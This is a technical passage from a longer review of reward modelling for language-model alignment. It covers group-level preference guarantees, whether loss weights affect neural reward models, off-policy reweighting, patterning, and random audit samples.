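Discarding 91% of the labels is a serious drawback. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and recovers the average reward must ignore every comparison on which the types disagree. A developer can use those comparisons by training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores. In their test on a relabelled version of the HH dataset, with three simulated preferences for length, the unanimity method raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%.

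### A guarantee for every group

All of these methods produce one policy for everybody. An assistant with user accounts may have information about the person it is answering, and can give different people different responses. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, use this to extend the guarantee of Nash learning from the population to each of many possibly overlapping groups.

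The algorithm, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), works on one prompt with $m$ candidate responses. It maintains a probability for each response in every group, and serves each user according to a weighted blend of the probabilities from that user's groups. Each training user makes one comparison, which updates all the groups the user belongs to. A woman over 45, for example, contributes to the estimates for women and for people over 45, so the algorithm doesn't need a separate dataset for every combination of groups.

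The algorithm can choose pairs in two ways. Passive sampling picks any two responses with equal probability. Active sampling draws one response from the current policy and the other uniformly from the rest, so the pair $\{a,b\}$ has probability

$$\frac{\pi(a)+\pi(b)}{m-1},$$

where $\pi$ is the policy for the current user. With four responses and a policy of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, each pair containing the favourite comes up 27% of the time and each other pair 7%. The algorithm knows these probabilities, so it corrects for them by inverse-probability weighting.

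Active sampling helps because passive sampling uses many labels on responses that users will seldom see. For a given error bound and $m$ candidates, the number of comparisons needed grows with $m-1$ under active sampling and with $m(m-1)/2$ under passive sampling. For 30 candidates, these expressions equal 29 and 435.

Small groups still need many comparisons. After $T$ comparisons, the leading term of the error bound for a group that makes up a share $p$ of users is proportional to $1/\sqrt{Tp}$, so a group of 5% needs about 20 times as many comparisons in total as the whole population to reach the same bound. Adding more groups has little effect, since the bound grows only logarithmically with their number.

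Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on data from a public tasting in which 3,369 people rated four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person from the ratings and measured satisfaction among people left out of training. The study used six overlapping groups, including everyone, women, people over 45 and people who knew little about coffee. In a second study, Claude Haiku 4.5 imitated 16 kinds of person and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" Worst-group distortion is the worst-served group's satisfaction under the best single mix of options, divided by its satisfaction under the policy.

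| Method | Coffee | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups, active pairs | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF with groups, passive pairs | 1.09 | 1.10 |
| GLHF without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Options at random, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee study, the two methods that learned one policy for everyone served the worst-off group less well than assigning coffees at random. They moved towards what most people liked, which several groups disliked. Knowing the groups reduced distortion far more than choosing which pairs to compare did, although in the study of answers, active sampling reached passive sampling's final level with half the comparisons.

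The main results assume that people always choose the option they rated higher, a case the theoretical guarantees don't cover, but GLHF still outperformed Nash learning when choices were noisier. The researchers picked the groups partly because their tastes differed from the average, which favours a method that uses group membership, and they did not compare GLHF with other such methods.

The guarantee assumes that the people who supply comparisons are a random sample of the people who will use the system. If the women who volunteer as raters have different tastes from the women who use the assistant, GLHF will learn the volunteers' tastes and apply them to all women.

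## Whether weights change a neural reward model

Weights for selection, raters and stakes all multiply each comparison's loss during training. Their effect is easy to work out in a reward model with a few coefficients. Some experiments suggest that they have no lasting effect in a large neural network. The theory behind those experiments is sound, but it describes networks trained for far longer than reward models usually are.

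### Why weights can fade in a large network

Weights influence which errors a model makes when it is too small to fit every label, but a network that can fit them all doesn't face that trade-off. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, networks classified more test images as dogs when dogs had more weight. After 1,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, the weights and the predictions showed no clear relationship. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed about a given test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting values. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), found consistent results.

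The reason is the shape of the log loss. Write $\Delta$ for the score gap between the response a rater chose and the one the rater rejected. Once a network has fitted the label, $\Delta$ is large and the loss is close to $e^{-\Delta}$. A weight $w$ changes this to

$$w\,e^{-\Delta} = e^{-(\Delta - \log w)},$$

so multiplying a loss by 9 has the same effect as subtracting 2.2 from the gap. That matters a great deal when gaps are around 2 and hardly at all when they are in the hundreds. Gaps do keep growing, because the loss on a fitted label always falls a little further if the scores move apart.

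For example, suppose the squares of two comparisons' gaps can add up to at most 9, and one comparison has nine times the weight of the other. The weighted loss is lowest when the heavier comparison has a gap of 2.7 and the lighter one a gap of 1.3. If further training raises the limit to 900, the best gaps are 22.2 and 20.1, close to the 21.2 each that equal weights would give.

As training continues, a linear model approaches the max-margin solution, which makes the smallest gap as large as possible for parameters of a given overall size. That solution depends on which comparisons are in the data, but Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* that weights within fixed positive limits don't change it, although they affect how fast training approaches it. Their bound on the remaining distance shrinks in proportion to $1/\log t$ after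 $t$ steps, so halving the bound reached at 1,000 steps takes 1 million steps. *Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) has a similar theorem for a class of overparameterized networks, which have more than enough parameters to fit every label. In these networks, the weights may still influence which of several equally good solutions training finds.

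### Noisy labels and a single pass through the data

Preference labels are noisy, but noise alone doesn't make the weights matter. When Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of their labels, the weights still made little difference because the network could fit the wrong labels too. The weights' effect depends on whether the data contain contradictions that the network can't fit, and a dataset with one label per comparison may contain none.

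Weights do matter when two raters disagree about the same comparison, because the model can't fit both choices. Suppose an older rater with a weight of 2.5 chose response A and a younger rater with a weight of 0.625 chose B. The best score gap is then $\log(2.5/0.625) = 1.39$ in A's favour, however long training lasts, whereas equal weights would give a gap of zero. Xu and colleagues prove more generally that, for linear models, the weights determine the solution on the part of the data that the model can't separate.

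A reward model with a frozen representation often can't separate its data. With 4,096 features, a linear layer can fit any set of labels on up to 4,096 comparisons in general position, and about half of all possible labellings of 8,192. Real preferences are more predictable than random labels and therefore easier to fit, so a set of 10,000 comparisons might or might not be separable. With 100,000 comparisons and the usual amount of disagreement, the layer couldn't separate the data, so weights would keep their effect however long it was trained.

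When developers train the entire network, the length of training matters more. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters for one epoch each. In a single pass, the network cannot memorise a comparison's label before it updates on that comparison. If developers drew the comparisons with known probabilities fixed in advance, the weighted gradient at each step is, on average, proportional to the gradient of the pool's loss at the current parameters. One weighted pass is therefore noisy gradient descent on the pool's loss, however large the network is. This no longer holds exactly on a second pass, because the parameters already depend on the labels.

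Byrd and Lipton's results for text also suggest that the weights would still affect the reward model. They fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases. Developers typically train for three or four epochs on this task, but with the more extreme weights, the share of sentence pairs that the model classified as paraphrases took more than 100 epochs to settle.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, explain what happens in those early stages. They trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network could distinguish the common digits by step 40 but not the rare ones until step 183. With weights, it improved on all four together and had largely finished by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional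 to how strongly it shows up in the labels. A tenfold imbalance makes the rare distinction take about $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ times as long to learn, and weights proportional to one over the square root of class frequency remove the delay. Training to the end gives the same result with or without weights.

An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, keeps the budget in the two-comparison example small. Byrd and Lipton found that this form of regularization restored part of the weights' influence, but that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. They were uneasy about relying on the penalty because its strength would then determine how much a weight of 9 counts, and the sampling design gives no basis for choosing that strength. The same objection applies to early stopping.

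A weight can change a model without improving it. For example, the caution model with separate coefficients for everyday and medical prompts needs no correction. Suppose training makes one pass through the 500 medical labels, starting from a coefficient of zero with a step size of 0.01. Without weights, the medical coefficient reaches about 0.87, and the model predicts that the cautious response wins 71% of the time, compared with a true share of 80%. The weight of 0.2 that corrects for over-sampling only slows the model's learning about medical prompts, so the coefficient reaches just 0.27 and the prediction 57%.

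### Two experiments with actively selected labels

Farquhar and colleagues tested their LURE weights for training models as well as for estimating losses. When they fitted a straight line to curved data, weighting lowered the test loss and brought the line close to the best possible one with few labels. For a Bayesian neural network, which averages predictions over many plausible parameter settings, weighting slightly raised the test loss on handwritten digits and lowered accuracy a little more noticeably. Weighting made no difference or slightly worsened performance in variants with images of clothing, a different approximation method and balanced classes.

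They attribute this to two opposing biases. Selecting hard examples makes the average loss on the labelled data too high, while overfitting makes it too low. When they measured both, overfitting was negligible for the straight line, about as large as the selection bias for the digits, and larger still for the clothing. On this account, the selection bias in unweighted active learning accidentally acts as regularization, and correcting it means that it no longer offsets the overfitting.

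Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021) tested that explanation in a follow-up, *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*. They used a network that averages over shallower and deeper versions of itself and relies more on the shallow ones when data are scarce. It overfitted less than the standard alternative, so weighting should have helped. But on the regression datasets they highlight, the weights removed the bias in the estimated loss without changing the trained network's test performance. The test is less conclusive because the paper describes the overfitting bias in these networks as smaller than the selection bias in one passage and larger in another.

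Murray and colleagues doubt that the biases can cancel, because they regard overfitting as variance, which can only add to the error on new data. They suggest that weighting reduced the bias but added about as much variance. If so, milder weights or more labels should make weighting worthwhile, but if the biases do cancel, developers would first need to reduce overfitting.

Both studies date from 2021 and used small networks on images or tables of numbers, so they provide little evidence about fine-tuning a large pretrained model on noisy preferences.

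### Correcting for a policy that has moved

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) makes the fullest use of importance weights in reward modelling, but it addresses a different mismatch. Developers train a reward model on responses from the original language model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, then use it to score responses from a policy $\pi$ that keeps changing. If the reward model is misspecified, its best fit generally differs between the two sets of responses, so even with unlimited labels on responses from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, it generally won't converge to the best fit for $\pi$'s current responses.

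New labels would fix this but cost money. Ackermann and colleagues instead reweight the existing comparisons by

$$r = \frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)\,\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}.$$

The probabilities of the prompt and of the rater's choice are the same in both distributions, so they cancel out of the weight. If the policy has become ten times as likely to produce one response and half as likely to produce the other, the comparison gets a weight of 5. The developer can compute this weight exactly if the responses came from a known model.

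In principle the reward model needs refitting after every policy update. The practical method works in stages:

1. Train a reward model on the labelled comparisons and optimise the policy against it for 100,000 sampled responses.
2. Compute the weights under the new policy and retrain the reward model on the same comparisons.
3. Continue from the current policy, now penalising drift from that policy instead of from the original model, and repeat.

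They tested this on summaries of Reddit posts and on short chatbot requests. A larger reward model replaced the human rater and also evaluated the results. The table shows how often it scored each method's responses above reference responses. WPO is an earlier method that multiplies the DPO loss by a weight based on the current policy's probabilities.

| Task and starting model | DPO | WPO | Ordinary RLHF | Two stages | Three stages |
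|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 47.0% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 77.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 64.5% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 71.5% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 10.9% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 64.5% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

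The staged method beats ordinary RLHF in every row, though only the first row averages several runs. It also did better when GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and the verdicts (70.4% against 57.0%). It took only 19% more computing time, because generating responses to train the policy takes far longer than refitting the reward model.

It is much less clear that the weights deserve the credit. The raw ratios are products over every word of two responses, so they vary enormously. To control the variance, Ackermann and colleagues replace $r$ with

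$$\left(\frac{r}{0.9 + 0.1\,r}\right)^{0.001}.$$

The fraction can't exceed 10, so the largest possible weight is $10^{0.001} = 1.002$. A comparison with a raw weight of $e^{-100}$, which is effectively zero, still gets a weight of 0.90. These weights are so nearly equal that the second reward model must be close to one trained without weights.

In single-run ablations on the summaries, ordinary RLHF won 59.6% of the time. Changing the reference point of the drift penalty while keeping the old reward model raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. Most of the gain therefore came from the new penalty. The rest could reflect the weights or the switch to a freshly trained reward model, whose errors the policy had not yet learned to exploit. Retraining the reward model with all weights equal to 1 would separate these explanations, but the paper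 does not include such a run.

Stronger weights did not help either. Without the cap, raising the exponent from 0.001 to 0.03 lowers the weight of that same comparison from 0.90 to 0.05. The win rate fell from 74.3% to 72.2%, a difference that random variation could explain.

Comparing DPO with WPO is a better test of weighting, because the two losses differ only in the weight. WPO did better in three of the four summary experiments and worse in both chat experiments. WPO's weights omit the original model's probabilities. Ackermann and colleagues point out that the weights therefore correct the mismatch properly only if the original model assigned every response the same probability.

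The paper uses the raw weights only in a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a reward model with four hidden units. There, the reweighted model was more accurate near the current policy, and repeating the process led to a nearly optimal policy. A network that small has to make errors somewhere, so this is the case where, in theory, weights should work.

### Weights computed pair by pair

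*Patterning in Practice* gives much stronger evidence that weights can change a large reward model. Wang and colleagues wanted to reduce the preference for long and heavily formatted answers that reward models learn from their training data. They measured this preference with RM-Bench, a test that pairs correct answers with incorrect ones. The correct answer is longer or more formatted in the Easy comparisons, and the incorrect answer is longer or more formatted in the Hard ones. In the Normal comparisons, the styles match. A Gemma 2 9B reward model trained on 74,508 public comparisons scored 87.6% on Easy and 42.4% on Hard, which is worse than guessing.

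Their method, called patterning, asks how much each training comparison contributes to such a pattern. They took the trained model and sampled 400 slightly different versions of its parameters, favouring versions that still fit the training data. For each version they recorded the loss $\ell_j$ on every training comparison, the average training loss $L$, and the loss $\phi$ on each RM-Bench split. The susceptibility of a split to comparison $j$ is

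$$\chi_j = -\operatorname{Cov}(\phi,\ \ell_j - L).$$

If the versions that fit comparison $j$ unusually well also tend to do well on the Hard split, $\chi_j$ is negative, and giving that comparison more weight should lower the Hard loss.

Wang and colleagues then chose a target, such as a higher loss on Easy and lower losses on Normal and Hard. They solved for the smallest weight changes that should move the losses in that direction, then retrained the model from scratch. A finer target had separate goals for five kinds of prompt. The table shows averages over five runs. RewardBench 2 is the more independent test, although the team consulted it when choosing the targets.

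| Training weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Three-part target | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Fifteen-part target | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

The weights behind the three-part target were moderate, with a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.56. Kish's formula would give them a design effect of only about 1.3. After one epoch in a 9-billion-parameter network, they raised accuracy on Hard by 14 points and lowered it on Easy by the same amount. The same weights, reused in other models, raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 13.6 points in a 27-billion-parameter one, but by only 2.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B. The large gain in the 27-billion-parameter model suggests that size alone does not make a network insensitive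 to weights.

Wang and colleagues' calculation gave 5.3% of the comparisons a negative weight, and they handled these by swapping the chosen and rejected responses. The intervention therefore reweighted the data and also reversed about 4,000 of the original labels, which no inverse-probability weight would do. Under the fifteen-part target, 18.1% of the comparisons had negative weights. A run that set the negative weights to zero would show how much the swaps contributed.

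As a side effect, the three-part target lowered accuracy by 44.1 points on Easy comparisons that test whether a model answers harmless questions that sound dangerous. Wang and colleagues traced most of the fall to 2,112 training comparisons, under 3% of the data, in which raters had rejected a short refusal in favour of a much longer answer. Patterning had treated these as examples of length bias and cut their average weight to 0.27. Setting their weights back to 1 reduced the fall to 13.3 points and left the improvement on Hard intact. A developer who applies selection weights could unknowingly cause similar damage if the selection rule happened to over-sample a small but important class of comparisons.

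Susceptibilities are not a substitute for inclusion probabilities. They push the model towards better scores on a chosen benchmark, regardless of the preferences in the pool, and computing them took about 2,000 hours on high-end GPUs. Inverse-probability weights take almost no computation and need no benchmark, but they are often far more uneven.

Neither these two studies nor the two 2021 experiments test the correction that matters most here. A test would train a reward network on comparisons that an active rule selected with recorded probabilities, once with inverse-probability weights and once without. The literature on active preference learning is too large to say confidently that nobody has done this. A good version would include a third run with the same weights shuffled randomly among the comparisons. The shuffled weights would add similar noise to training without correcting anything,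 so this run would help separate the effect of added variance from the effect of removing bias.

### Corrections that do not weight the loss

Developers can instead sub-sample the data, which Byrd and Lipton suggest when data are plentiful. They found that removing examples of one class changed a network's predictions even after long training, and that weights did not undo the change. In the caution example, a developer would keep all 500 everyday labels and a random 56 of the 500 medical ones, which restores the 90/10 mix. The variance of the overall share is only about 7% higher than with weighting, because weighting already gave the medical labels little influence. But a network that can distinguish the two kinds of prompt loses nearly nine-tenths of the medical labels it could have learned from.

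Duplicating the under-represented labels, as PAIR does, avoids that waste. But a max-margin solution does not depend on how many copies of a comparison there are, so the effect of duplication would fade, like the effect of weights, if training went on long enough.

Another option is to use weights only where their effect is known to persist. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies how to choose loss weights when developers retrain just the last layer of a network and have more examples than parameters. A developer could train the full reward network without weights, freeze everything but the last layer, and refit that layer with weights. This can correct how the existing features combine into a score, but it can't create a feature that the network failed to learn. For larger models, *Thumb on the Scale* also cites work on the vector scaling loss, a modified loss that works where ordinary weights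 are ineffective. That work concerns classification, where each example belongs to a class, so it would need to be adapted for comparisons.

Adding a missing input is better still, where possible. An explicit label for prompt type may add little, because a network can usually infer the type from the prompt, but it can't infer who the rater was. In the gun-control example, if 60% of the raters come from the group that likes answers that take a side, a model without rater information learns a score gap of 0.32 in favour of such answers. A model that also receives the rater's group learns gaps of $+2.2$ and $-2.2$. The developer can then average these in the population's proportions, 50/50, and get zero. The mix of raters no longer affects the result, as long as both groups supplied enough labels, and the developer can change the target proportions later without retraining. The volunteers in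 each group still have to resemble the rest of that group.

### A random audit subset

Weighting is least controversial in evaluation. Farquhar and colleagues found that weights could harm a neural network in training, but they still recommend them for estimating its loss on test data, because a network can't overfit labels it never trained on. If selection probabilities are very uneven, a simpler approach is to draw a small random sample from the target before active selection begins, have raters label it, and keep it out of training. Every comparison in this sample has a weight of 1, and the sample includes comparisons that a top-score rule would never pick.

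At Lambert's prices, 500 human labels would cost from about $500 to more than $5,000. If a reward model agrees with 75% of them, the standard error of its accuracy is 1.9 percentage points. Testing two reward models on the same 500 labels gives a more precise comparison. If the weighted and unweighted models disagree on 10% of them, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a difference of 3 points would be detectable.

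However, the audit should not rely on accuracy alone, because Du and colleagues, among others, found selection effects that hardly changed it. The audit should also compare predicted and actual shares of choices within important groups, such as medical prompts or long responses. In the one-coefficient caution model, the unweighted fit predicts that the cautious response wins 55% of the time. In an audit of 500 random comparisons, it would win about 35% of the time, with a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. The gap is more than nine standard errors, even though the model's training loss looked normal.

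A developer can also use an audit to answer Byrd and Lipton's question about how to choose the penalty or the stopping point. The developer trains several versions, with and without weights, and keeps the one with the lowest loss on the random sample. Because that version was chosen for its low loss on the sample, the loss slightly understates its true error, so the developer needs to hold back part of the sample for a final check. If medical prompts make up 10% of use, a random sample of 500 comparisons contains only about 50 medical ones. A developer who cares about medical prompts should over-sample them in the audit too, using fixed sampling probabilities and weights that correct for them.
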